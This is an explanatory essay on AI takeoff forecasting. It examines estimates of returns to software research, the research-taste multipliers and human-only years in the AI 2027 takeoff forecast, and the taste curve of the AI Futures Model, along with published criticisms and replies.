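The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who compared research input with results in the US economy and in several narrower fields. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Research input rose almost thirtyfold over the period without a comparable rise in productivity growth. Dividing productivity growth by input growth gives an *r* of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate is 0.32, which means each doubling of productivity takes an almost ninefold rise in cumulative research.

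Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the law with random variation to the same data and got an *r* of about 0.25. They also found that the data barely support the law. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as 3 independent years would. They could not statistically rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. In their view, anyone who believes that the number of researchers drove productivity must have reasons beyond these data. Part of the problem is the input measure, which is spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men.

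Software should resemble AI research more closely than the whole economy does. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, because its developers estimate the gain from each new version and record the many tests they run on proposed changes, which gives detailed measures of both output and input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of Erdil and colleagues' results, gives an *r* of 0.83 for Stockfish with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be 1. Progress was also uneven. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks, and a smooth growth law can't produce a jump like that.

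Epoch's median estimates are above 1 in four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. These estimates are much weaker than the one for chess because Epoch had only an average growth rate for the software in each field, and used the number of people publishing on the subject as the input. Each estimate is in effect a prior belief adjusted by one data point, so Epoch gives more weight to chess. *GATE*, the economic model described earlier, uses an *r* of 1.25 based on this work and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the exponent behind it.

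Researchers at Epoch later extended the estimates to language models. Using the number of natural language processing papers as the input, they again got a central estimate above 1, higher than for vision or reinforcement learning. They also tried a method based on OpenAI's compute and staff since late 2022. They estimated that compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research input, based on how OpenAI splits its research spending between compute and people. Dividing software growth by the weighted growth of the inputs gives an *r* of about 0.96.

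The *r* of 0.96 is for a company whose compute keeps growing, but in a software intelligence explosion only the research labour grows. If labour has a third of the weight, *r* falls to a third of its value, or about 0.3. Epoch's researchers note that the same adjustment would put all of their estimates below 1.

Forethought makes a much smaller adjustment for fixed compute, lowering *r* from 4 to 3. Its equation gives labour and compute equal weight, so this reduction makes sense only if useful experiment compute has grown about a third as fast as the number of researchers. Forethought can defend this with its observation that the number of full-scale experiments has hardly grown, so the dispute is partly about which experiments matter.

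### Measuring progress down or up

Researchers also disagree about what to count as software progress. One approach holds performance fixed and measures how much the compute needed to reach it falls. OpenAI defined algorithmic efficiency this way, as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. The other approach holds compute fixed and measures how much performance improves. Takeoff forecasters care mostly about performance improvements, because matching an existing AI with less compute doesn't produce an AI with better ideas. But reductions in compute are much easier to measure.

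Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes the best-known measurement of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which Hernandez and Brown made for OpenAI. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch objects that this result depends on the benchmark and the level of performance they chose. If the level is easy to reach, early models can reach it by using more compute, and improvements in algorithms look smaller.

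Epoch's estimate for computer vision is a doubling every 9 months. Forethought attributes the difference to hardware scale. It argues that Epoch's figure includes the easy discoveries researchers made each time they got access to more compute, while OpenAI's comparison at a fixed level of performance excludes them. Since a software intelligence explosion would not bring more compute, Forethought multiplies its estimate of *r* by 9/16.

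For recent language models, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the compute later developers need to match an existing capability may fall by a factor of 60 a year. Using that factor instead of the threefold growth in the calculation with OpenAI's figures would raise *r* from about 0.96 to about 3.6. That would be a mistake if, as seems likely, catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows that the capability is possible and may be able to copy published methods or train on the leader's output. The estimate excludes proprietary models without good compute figures, which the post says probably makes it too low.

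Forethought starts from Epoch's data on computer vision, which give 1.4 doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of the research workforce. It doubles this to 2.8, using the exchange rate described earlier between training efficiency and workers. It then raises the figure to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Adjusting for fixed compute lowers the figure to 3, and adjusting for fixed hardware scale lowers it to 1.7. Forethought then subtracts 0.5 because it expects returns to worsen as software approaches its limits, and gets a median estimate of 1.2.

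Without the two upward adjustments, *r* would be about 0.4. With them, but with Epoch's factor of three in place of Forethought's allowance for fixed compute, it would be about 0.5. Whether a software intelligence explosion happens therefore depends on adjustments based mostly on judgement.

Epoch's researchers doubt that *r* must rise when a model counts gains in AI intelligence as well as in the number of AIs. Very intelligent AI might be far more valuable to research than a larger number of ordinary AIs, which would make *r* higher. But the model would then also have to measure research output as intelligence, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and that would make *r* lower. They see little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers, so they can't say which effect is larger.

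### Why Epoch wants experiments

Epoch's researchers think more of the same data would not settle whether *r* is above 1, because the inputs and outputs are both badly measured. Discoveries spread between fields, so a count of papers on language misses relevant work elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that owes much to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies leaves out academic research. Epoch's researchers suspect that academic inputs have grown more slowly, in which case including them would raise *r*. For outputs, they have only an average rate of improvement and must assume that it was constant.

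They also doubt that the growth law still holds at the speeds of an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which research input grows by a few percent a year, but forecasters now apply it to workforces that could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the law implies that an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, though in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

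Epoch's researchers propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover, which would show directly how much a shortage of compute holds back good ideas. They also suggest experiments to separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms, and to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. But testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

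## The taste multipliers in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to estimate the effect of better ideas without the experiments that Epoch's researchers propose. Their April 2025 forecast counts better taste as part of the speed-up from AI. That speed-up rises from 5x for the superhuman coder to 2,000x for artificial superintelligence, and they attribute everything above 25x to AI that is more skilled than the best human researcher.

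### From human years to calendar time

The forecast starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and holds compute constant from then on. For each step from one AI to the next, Kokotajlo and Lifland first consider how long a fixed group of human researchers would take to build the next AI if their company had the current one but couldn't use it for research, and couldn't do a larger training run than the current one needed. This is the "human-only" time. Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate the speed-up from AI at the start and end of the step. They simulate the step many times, drawing the human-only time at random and raising the speed-up as the work proceeds.

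At a constant speed-up of 5, four human-only years would take 0.8 years. The rising speed-up shortens this. Suppose equal shares of the work multiply the speed-up by equal factors. A step with human-only time *H*, in which the speed-up goes from $m_1$ to $m_2$, then takes:

$$T = \frac{H}{m_1}\cdot\frac{1-m_1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

For a step that takes 19 human-only years, with a speed-up that rises from 25 to 250, *T* is 0.30 years, which matches the published median. The formula also gives the published 0.16 years for the last step.

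| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Speed-up | Calendar time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or zero with 15% probability | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

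The simulation's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. The three medians in the table add up to only nine months, less than the simulation's year, because medians of distributions with long upper tails don't add. The scenario is a little faster than the forecast and reaches superintelligence in December 2027.

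The four-year estimate for the first step combines several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that the superhuman coder lacks only skills it could learn in new training environments (simulated tasks for practice) without extra compute. They think human engineers would need about two years to build these environments. They give a 30% chance that the environments would need much more compute and another 30% chance that there is a scientific obstacle, and guess about five years for each case.

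In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland defended dividing human-only time by the speed-up. He argued that the takeoff forecast avoids the timelines model's mistake about diminishing returns, because people and AI start from the same AI and have to make the same discoveries. A human-only estimate of four years should therefore already allow for ideas getting harder to find. The division is valid if the estimators did allow for this.

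### A speed-up of 5 for the superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland list five ways cheap, fast coding would change research, guess a range for each, and multiply the ranges together. They later extended the list to cover the superhuman AI researcher.

| Factor | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
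| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fewer bugs and earlier stopping | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better taste through more thinking | none | 2 to 8 |
| Better taste through better thinking | none | 1.5 to 5 |
| Total speed-up (90% interval) | 5.8 (3.4 to 10) | 417 (130 to 1,900) |

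The largest factor for the coder comes from companies splitting their compute among several teams, which they do because a team can't use many chips while it is still writing code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving all the compute to a team that has a fifth of it would make the team only 1.5 times as fast today. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and the extra compute could make it about 5 times as fast.

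The other gains also come from getting more out of the same compute. AI coders could check each experiment for bugs before it runs, watch overnight runs that nobody monitors now, and write the extra code needed to test several variables at once. But copies of one AI share its blind spots and can't offer each other a different perspective, although they could still ask the human staff.

The midpoints of the coder's five ranges multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5. They considered that the coder would probably help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure. But they also considered that the same method gives an implausibly high result for the superhuman AI researcher.

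### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

That implausible result is the 417 in the table. The two taste factors account for a factor of about 11 at their midpoints, more than any other pair. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the estimate aside because it "feels too high". They also have some evidence that people overestimate when they multiply separate gains. In the survey of AI company employees described earlier, the answers about particular gains multiplied to about 14, above the average direct estimate of 5. Overlap between the factors probably explains part of the difference. For example, a company that already stops bad experiments early saves less by making them smaller.

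The same problem presumably affects the coder's speed-up of 5.8. If it were also too high by a factor of 2.8, the corrected speed-up would be about 2, and the first step would take about nine months rather than five.

For the second estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland start by supposing that every human researcher at the company works 30 times as fast. Each researcher then has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had told them that with a tenth of their current compute, they would work at about 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a speed-up of about 7. Their formula actually gives 26%, for a speed-up of nearly 8, but the difference is small compared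 with the uncertainty in the poll.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiply by 3 because there are also 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because each one is as good as the company's best. The 2.5 comes from asking eight researchers how much faster a company would go if all its staff were as good as its best rather than its median. The median answer was 6.25, and they take the square root because a real company already employs some excellent people. Finally, they multiply by a guess of 0.25 to 0.95 for lost diversity, which brings the total to 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

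Because AI doesn't sleep, its effective speed advantage over people exceeds 30. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 for this reason, but Kokotajlo kept it at 7 because he was reluctant to extrapolate the poll further.

The third estimate starts from the survey of five employees. The survey question described 30 AI copies of each employee working 30 times as fast, which is close to the definition of the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the doubled average by the same 2.5 for competence and get 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112. The more exact conversion given earlier, 9 instead of 10, would give about 22.

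Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so closely, and settled on 25. But both methods include the same factor of 2.5. Without it, each gives about 10. One of these estimates comes from a six-person poll and several guesses, and the other from five people whose answers ranged from 1.5 to 20.

### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

The eight researchers also estimated how much of the 6.25-fold gain came from taste. Their median answer was 3.25, so a company whose staff all had its best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had the median researcher's taste. The superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the median and best researchers, a factor of 3.25 squared, or about 10.6. Multiplying 25 by roughly 10 gives 250.

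Kokotajlo and Lifland use 3.25 here rather than 6.25 because they expect compute, not engineering, to limit research by this stage. Using 6.25, whose square is 39, would give a speed-up of nearly 1,000. If the taste gap were 2 instead, the superintelligent AI researcher would speed up research only 100-fold.

Superintelligence requires a further advance, which the AI 2027 takeoff forecast measures in multiples of the jump just described. Exceeding the best person in a whole field, rather than in one company, takes about three-quarters of a jump. Exceeding the best people at every other cognitive task takes about half a jump more. Together, these 1.25 jumps would multiply the speed-up by 10^1.25, or about 18. The forecast lowers this multiplier to 8 to account for expected diminishing returns, which gives a speed-up of 2,000.

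Both multiplications assume that a pattern among human researchers continues beyond the best of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this assumption because they think experiment selection could improve at least a thousandfold above the human range.

### Where the 19 years come from

To estimate the human-only times after the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland return to a version of the growth law, in which each doubling of cumulative research doubles the AI's research ability *r* times. They measure cumulative research in years of work at the 2025 pace, and guess that an automated version of the company's median researcher arrives after about 10 research-years. Human researchers would then need 5 more, they guess, to automate the best researcher.

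Going from 10 to 15 research-years is about 0.58 doublings (log₂(15/10)). The AI 2027 takeoff forecast takes the gap between the median and best researcher to be worth about a fivefold speed-up, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an *r* of about 4.

The next gap is twice as large, so it takes twice as many doublings of research. Each gap multiplies cumulative research by 1.5, so two gaps multiply it by 2.25:

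$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 = 18.75 \text{ years}$$

The fivefold gain and *r* don't appear in this formula, because the forecasters estimated the 5 years directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an alternative case in which people need 10 years to get from the median researcher to the best, so *r* is 2.3 and the next step takes 60 years.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast calculates the last step in the same way. Lifland raised the 1.25 jumps to 1.5 because *r* should fall as software improves, as he explained in the comments on the LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. With every input at its middle value, 1.5 jumps take about 80 years. The simulation's median is 95 years, and its upper limit of a million years shows how quickly the formula's result grows when the inputs are unfavourable.

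Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the gap between the median and the best researcher as fivefold when calculating *r* but as 3.25-fold when calculating the speed-up. The speed-ups in the forecast imply an *r* below 4. A rise in the speed-up from 25 to 250 over 19 human-only years implies an *r* of about 2.8, and a rise from 250 to 2,000 over the next 95 implies about 1.6. The AI Futures Project later gave nearly the same values for this forecast, 2.77 and 1.56.

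### Recomputing with a smaller gap or lower returns

Forethought's median estimate of *r* is 1.2, and nobody has measured the taste gap well. We can put other values into the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, leaving the starting speed-up at 25 and the cumulative research at 15 years:

| Assumption | Implied or assumed *r* | Human-only time | Final speed-up | Calendar time |
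|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 | 19 years | 250 | 0.3 years |
| Taste gap of 2 | 1.7 | 19 years | 100 | 0.4 years |
| *r* of 1.2, fivefold gap for the distance | 1.2 | 204 years | 250 | 3.2 years |
| *r* of 1.2 and taste gap of 2 | 1.2 | 33 years | 100 | 0.7 years |

The smaller taste gap by itself adds only about six weeks. It adds more time to the last step, which research would start at a speed-up of 100 instead of 250. If that step's gain shrinks in proportion, the whole takeoff takes about 16 months instead of about 10.

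Lowering *r* to 1.2 has a much larger effect, lengthening the takeoff from about a year to about 14 years. The step to the superintelligent AI researcher takes over three years, and the last step takes about ten more, even at 1.25 jumps. If we measure the distance with the survey's 3.25 instead of the fivefold gap, the total is about 4 years. The inconsistency between the two gaps is harmless in the published calculation, but here it changes the answer by about a decade.

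The combined case is shorter than the one with a fivefold gap because a smaller taste gap also leaves less distance to cover. But the superintelligent AI researcher in the combined case is a weaker system, because its definition depends on how much human researchers differ.

Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation that their forecast doesn't model uncertainty in the speed-ups, so the wide intervals on their dates come only from the human-only times. Their second method gave a range of 8 to 139 for the superhuman AI researcher's speed-up. If we use those values in place of 25 and scale the later speed-ups to match, the takeoff lasts about two years with a speed-up of 8 and four months with 139.

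Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected a slower takeoff. For the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, the median estimates from three of them were 11.5 years of human-only work and one calendar year, compared with 19 years and 0.3 years in the published forecast. Their medians imply an average speed-up of roughly 12 during that step, while the published forecast implies about 64.

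### Criticisms and replies

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* praises the forecast as unusually thorough but objects that it depends on a long series of guesses, each building on the one before. The final date therefore deserves less confidence than any single guess. Lifland replied in the comments that the forecast was "very flawed" but better than any earlier evidence or intuition he had. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

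The post's main objection was that speed-ups as high as 2,000x require nearly every part of AI development to go faster, including data collection and evaluation design. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the milestones already require this, because a superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people at whatever would otherwise hold research back. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the writer withdrew the objection but still doubted that the highest speed-ups were possible.

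The reply makes the speed-ups easier to defend, but it makes the estimate of four years for humans working without AI help harder to defend. Greenblatt thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to be competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. If so, human researchers would have four years to turn an excellent coder into something close to a general expert. The follow-up post suggests that the estimates of human-only time to the milestones may be too low. A participant in the original exchange instead thought that the human-only times were somewhat too long and the speed-ups too high, and expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall.

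An essay by the same writer, published on Second Thoughts, gives one combination of improvements that would produce the scenario's 2,500-fold speed-up: choosing experiments 10 times as well, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and using 1/25 as much compute per experiment. The essay describes any one of these as a remarkable achievement. The first two are improvements in research taste, so together they would require taste 50 times as good.

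A commenter on the follow-up post defended large speed-ups by imagining an AI company with the same compute as OpenAI but only 300 researchers of ordinary ability, who thought 100 times as slowly as people do now. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI, so much faster and better researchers should make much faster progress. This is a reasonable argument that labour matters, but speeding researchers up need not help as much as slowing them down hurts. Slow researchers leave chips idle, but once fast researchers have all the chips busy, they can do better only by running more useful experiments.

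Other critics dispute the returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch expect *r* to be near or below 1 after accounting for experiment compute and data. Davidson's best guess was 2 in his earlier work, and later 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that these estimates mostly measure how much less compute new methods need to match old results, and so miss new capabilities that old methods might never reach with any amount of compute. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, which they think is not enough. The example shows that some capabilities are out of reach for some methods, but we can't infer from it whether *r* is 2 or 4.

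Second Thoughts also criticized the step from excellent AI research to excellence at everything, pointing out that the forecast leaves no time to learn from real-world use. For example, when Waymo rented a San Francisco parking lot for its idle driverless cars, the cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which its developers hadn't foreseen. Lifland answered a similar criticism on LessWrong by arguing that the skills needed for long and varied research projects should transfer to other work, and that AI with superhuman data efficiency could learn the rest quickly. He conceded that the forecast didn't justify this properly because he and Kokotajlo hadn't got around to it.

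An error here would hardly change the date if the speed-ups were right. If the transfer to other tasks took a whole jump rather than half of one, people would need almost 60 more years, but speed-ups of 250 to 2,000 would cut that to about five weeks. The delay would be much longer if the missing skills needed real-world experience, which faster thinking can't replace.

Some of the best-known criticisms of AI 2027 concern its timelines model, which forecasts when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson and titotal, a blogger, had identified problems in that model. He accepted some of their points and changed it. Their criticisms don't apply directly to the takeoff calculation, which takes the coder's arrival in March 2027 as given, but they matter indirectly because Lifland expects a later arrival to go with a slower takeoff. He thinks that if full automation of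 coding requires more compute and better algorithms, each later step probably does too.

Lifland's main criticism of the takeoff forecast is that it is hard to know how to ask people to estimate human-only years. He based some of the estimates on Kokotajlo's ideas and extrapolated roughly from those to the later milestones. His later median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence is two years, with an 80th percentile of about ten. Part of the increase from the original forecast may come from the automated coder being an easier starting point.

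## Taste that grows with effective compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced that forecast in December 2025, uses a curve that gives AI research taste at every level of effective compute, instead of estimates of human-only years. This lets Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues calculate the speed-up at each milestone, which they previously had to guess. They built the model around taste because they expect better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

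### A curve for AI taste

Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, summarised the equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong version of the December announcement. The model assumes that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, with a multiplier of 1 for the median researcher and 3.70 for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53.

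The model places AI on the same scale. Its position *s*, in standard deviations above the median human researcher, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, *E*:

$$s = k\,\log_{10}E + c \qquad T = 1.53^{\,s}$$

Here *T* is the AI's taste multiplier and *k* is the taste slope, in standard deviations per tenfold rise in effective compute. The constant *c* fixes how much taste AI has at the moment it automates coding. The two equations combine into a power law:

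$$T \propto E^{m} \qquad m \approx 0.18\,k$$

The exponent *m* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. It combines two guesses: how fast AI moves up the human scale, and how much taste increases with each step. A forecaster who thinks the best researchers are only slightly better than the median gets a low *m* even if AI moves up the scale quickly.

Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Research effort raises software efficiency through the growth law. Higher software efficiency increases effective compute, which raises taste again.

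Taste in this model depends only on effective compute. The equations leave out what researchers learn from running experiments and seeing what happens, which is where humans get much of their judgement. A company that ran far more experiments might therefore develop better taste from the same effective compute. The equations also leave out the possibility that taste becomes outdated as the field moves on to methods that nobody has experience with.

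### Averaging the taste of a company

An AI replaces every human researcher whose taste it exceeds, and the company's taste is the average over the humans and AIs then choosing experiments. If the researchers' taste follows the lognormal distribution, the company's average taste without AI is about 1.09, slightly above the median because the distribution has a long upper tail.

| AI's taste relative to human researchers | Company's taste compared with no AI |
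|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 1.02 times |
| Median | 1.12 times |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.46 times |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.1 times |
| 99.9th percentile (3.1 above) | 3.4 times |

AI therefore adds little until it passes most of the staff. After that the company's taste follows the AI's almost exactly.

Kwa doubted that averaging researchers' taste is right, because the best people at a company set directions for everyone else. In a company of 1,000, the single best researcher accounts for 0.0037 of the average of 1.09. Replacing her with a median researcher would cut the company's research effort by about 0.25%, which seems too small for someone who decides what hundreds of colleagues work on.

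One of the model's developers replied that they had meant to replace the mean but hadn't got to it in time. A more faithful version would be complicated because it would need a separate budget of experiment compute for each person and AI. The developer added that the model also ignores complementarity between human and AI taste, so it leaves out any benefit a mixed team gets from having different strengths.

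The objection matters most in the stage between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. If good leadership already gives the human company an effective taste of 2 instead of 1.09, an AI that matches the best human would improve the company's taste 1.85-fold rather than 3.4-fold, and this stage would go more slowly. The objection matters much less once AI does all the research, because then there are no human researchers to average over.

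### When better taste is enough by itself

A taste-only singularity requires better taste alone to make each doubling of the research speed-up faster than the last. To see when that happens, suppose AI does all the research. Throughput and training compute are constant, so effective compute is proportional to software efficiency *S*, and research effort is proportional to $S^{m}$. Putting this into the growth law gives:

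$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with software efficiency if *m* is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

The AI Futures Project measures how sharply progress speeds up or slows down with a number *b*, the length of each doubling of the speed-up divided by the length of the one before. Each doubling of software takes $2^{\beta-m}$ times as long as the last. With throughput fixed, the speed-up is proportional to taste, so doubling it takes 1/*m* doublings of software. Over that many doublings the change compounds to:

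$$b = \left(2^{\,\beta-m}\right)^{1/m} = 2^{\,\beta/m-1}$$

In the project's median case, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, which gives a *b* of 1.21. Each doubling of the speed-up takes about 20% longer than the last, so there is no taste-only singularity. The slowdown is gradual because doubling the speed-up takes a 16-fold rise in software efficiency, or four doublings, and each of those takes only 5% longer than the one before it.

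The AI 2027 takeoff forecast fits the same formula if 1/*r* replaces β/*m*, where *r* counts doublings of the speed-up rather than of software. Its two values of *r*, 2.77 and 1.56, give *b* values of 0.64 and 0.78, which the project summarises as about 0.7. The equivalent *r* in the new median case is 0.79.

If the first doubling of the speed-up took a year, five doublings would take about seven and a half years at a *b* of 1.21 and less than three at 0.7. At 0.7, infinitely many doublings would take about three years and four months if nothing stopped them. The formula can't give a *b* below 0.5, however steep the taste slope is. The forecasters list this as a limitation but don't think it rules out very fast takeoffs, since at 0.5 all the doublings together would take only twice as long as the first.

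These calculations leave out the ceiling on taste, which the full model includes. The forecasters say the ceiling usually makes little difference before superintelligence, though it slows progress somewhat.

### How steep the taste slope is

The AI 2027 forecast explicitly estimated the gap between median and top researchers, and the forecasters consider their new β fairly aggressive, meaning it favours fast progress. They conclude that most of the change in *b* comes from the taste slope, which the old forecast never estimated.

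We can work backwards from *b* to the slope. The table holds β at 0.315 and the top researcher's taste at 3.70.

| Case | Standard deviations per tenfold rise in effective compute | Rise in effective compute that takes AI from median to top human taste | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, median | 1.35 | 200-fold | 1.21 |
| Threshold for a taste-only singularity | 1.7 | 60-fold | 1.00 |
| Slope that would reproduce AI 2027 | 3.5 | 8-fold | 0.7 |

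Effective compute grows 13-fold a year in METR's starting figures. At that pace, AI's research taste would go from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's in about two years at the model's median slope, and in under ten months at the AI 2027 slope. With everything else fixed, taste alone could sustain an explosion if this took about a year and seven months or less, a few months faster than at the median slope.

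The forecasters estimated the slope from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other metrics, assuming that research taste would behave similarly. This is a sensible starting point because nobody has a long record of AI taste, but there are several reasons to expect taste to follow those metrics only loosely.

The estimate of how quickly AI crosses the human range is probably biased towards fast crossings because of selection. We can only time a crossing on metrics where AI has passed through the human range or got well into it, so skills on which AI has stalled below the weakest humans contribute little to the estimate.

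Metrics also tend to cover tasks that somebody can score, and developers can train AI directly on those tasks. As with coding, this probably makes the tasks easier for AI to learn than research judgement.

The choice of human population matters too. A standard deviation among the researchers at a leading AI company covers a narrower range of ability than one among the general public, because the company has already selected its staff. AI would climb more of these narrow steps for the same gain in ability. A slope taken from measurements on a broader population would then be too low for researchers. This pushes in the opposite direction from the other two problems, and I see no way to net them out — 

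the record of past crossings doesn't show which effect is larger. The threshold slope is only about 27% above the median estimate, and an analogy this loose can't settle a difference of that size.

A separate estimate agrees in direction with the model's median. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a tenfold rise in effective compute moves AI up about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, with "huge error bars". In the formula, 1.2 gives a *b* of 1.34. The two slopes aren't quite comparable, because Redwood's tenfold rise also provides three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast. A developer who used all of it to improve quality would presumably get more than 1.2.

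The model also has to extend the curve far beyond any human. A superintelligent AI researcher sits about 9 standard deviations above the median, where the formula gives a taste multiplier of roughly 50. Kwa said he had no idea whether a researcher at that level would really find research ideas 50 times as good. One of the developers replied that the ceiling on taste bends the curve downwards at high levels, and that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range. In a survey of 12 people, each standard deviation was worth about as much near the top of the human range as over the upper half as a whole. The developer advised taking this result "with a huge grain of salt", and the survey provides no evidence about the 6 standard deviations above the best human.

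Closing the 6-standard-deviation gap between the best human's taste and that of the superintelligent AI researcher takes about a 38,000-fold increase in effective compute at the median slope. At the slope that would reproduce AI 2027, it takes less than a 60-fold increase.

### What the simulations give

The forecasters run the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. With Lifland's parameter ranges, 38% of the simulations have a taste-only singularity, and 17% have a *b* below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as AI 2027. The model's probability that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence goes as fast as the AI 2027 median is also 38%, by coincidence.

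A takeoff can be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the AI Futures Model lets compute grow and AI 2027 did not. A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose compute grows at a steady rate and experiment throughput rises with its square root. If taste never improved, software efficiency would settle at a growth rate about 1.6 times that of compute. With taste improving at the median *m*, the growth rate would climb over several years towards 11 times that of compute:

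$$\frac{m+0.5}{\beta-m} = \frac{0.748}{0.067} \approx 11$$

When *m* is just below β, the denominator is small because taste almost keeps up with the rising difficulty of ideas. Modest growth in compute makes up the rest, so the difference between having a taste-only singularity and narrowly missing one matters less than it seems to.

The AI Futures Model produces a less extreme distribution of outcomes than AI 2027, where the simulations tended to either explode or stall. The forecasters attribute the difference mainly to compute growth, based on what they call a shallow investigation.

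With Lifland's parameters, the median simulation takes about five years from the automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo both expect a faster takeoff, with Lifland's median at two years and Kokotajlo's at a year and a half. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 26% to 30%, and of one in under three years from 43% to 60%.

His main reason is that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would matter most in the slower simulations. He also thinks AI companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move towards research that needs less experiment compute. The two forecasters' medians are therefore well under half of the model's, and most of that difference comes from their judgement. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on when coding will be automated, and thinks arguments about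 how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about any one parameter.

In the simulations, early takeoffs also tend to be fast. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* lower than AI 2027's, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the forecasters assumed a correlation between how quickly coding ability improves and how quickly taste improves. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. He suggests that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated so much compute by then that the takeoff could be extremely fast.

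The model's behaviour goes against that suggestion. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader noticed that a setting which should only affect when coding is automated also lengthened the takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer then delayed the automated coder to about the start of 2040 in two ways, and both times superintelligence followed about four years and two months later. The developer's best guess was that compute grows more slowly by then, so it speeds up a later takeoff less, although the efficiency of AI coders at the start might also matter.

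### Which parameters matter most

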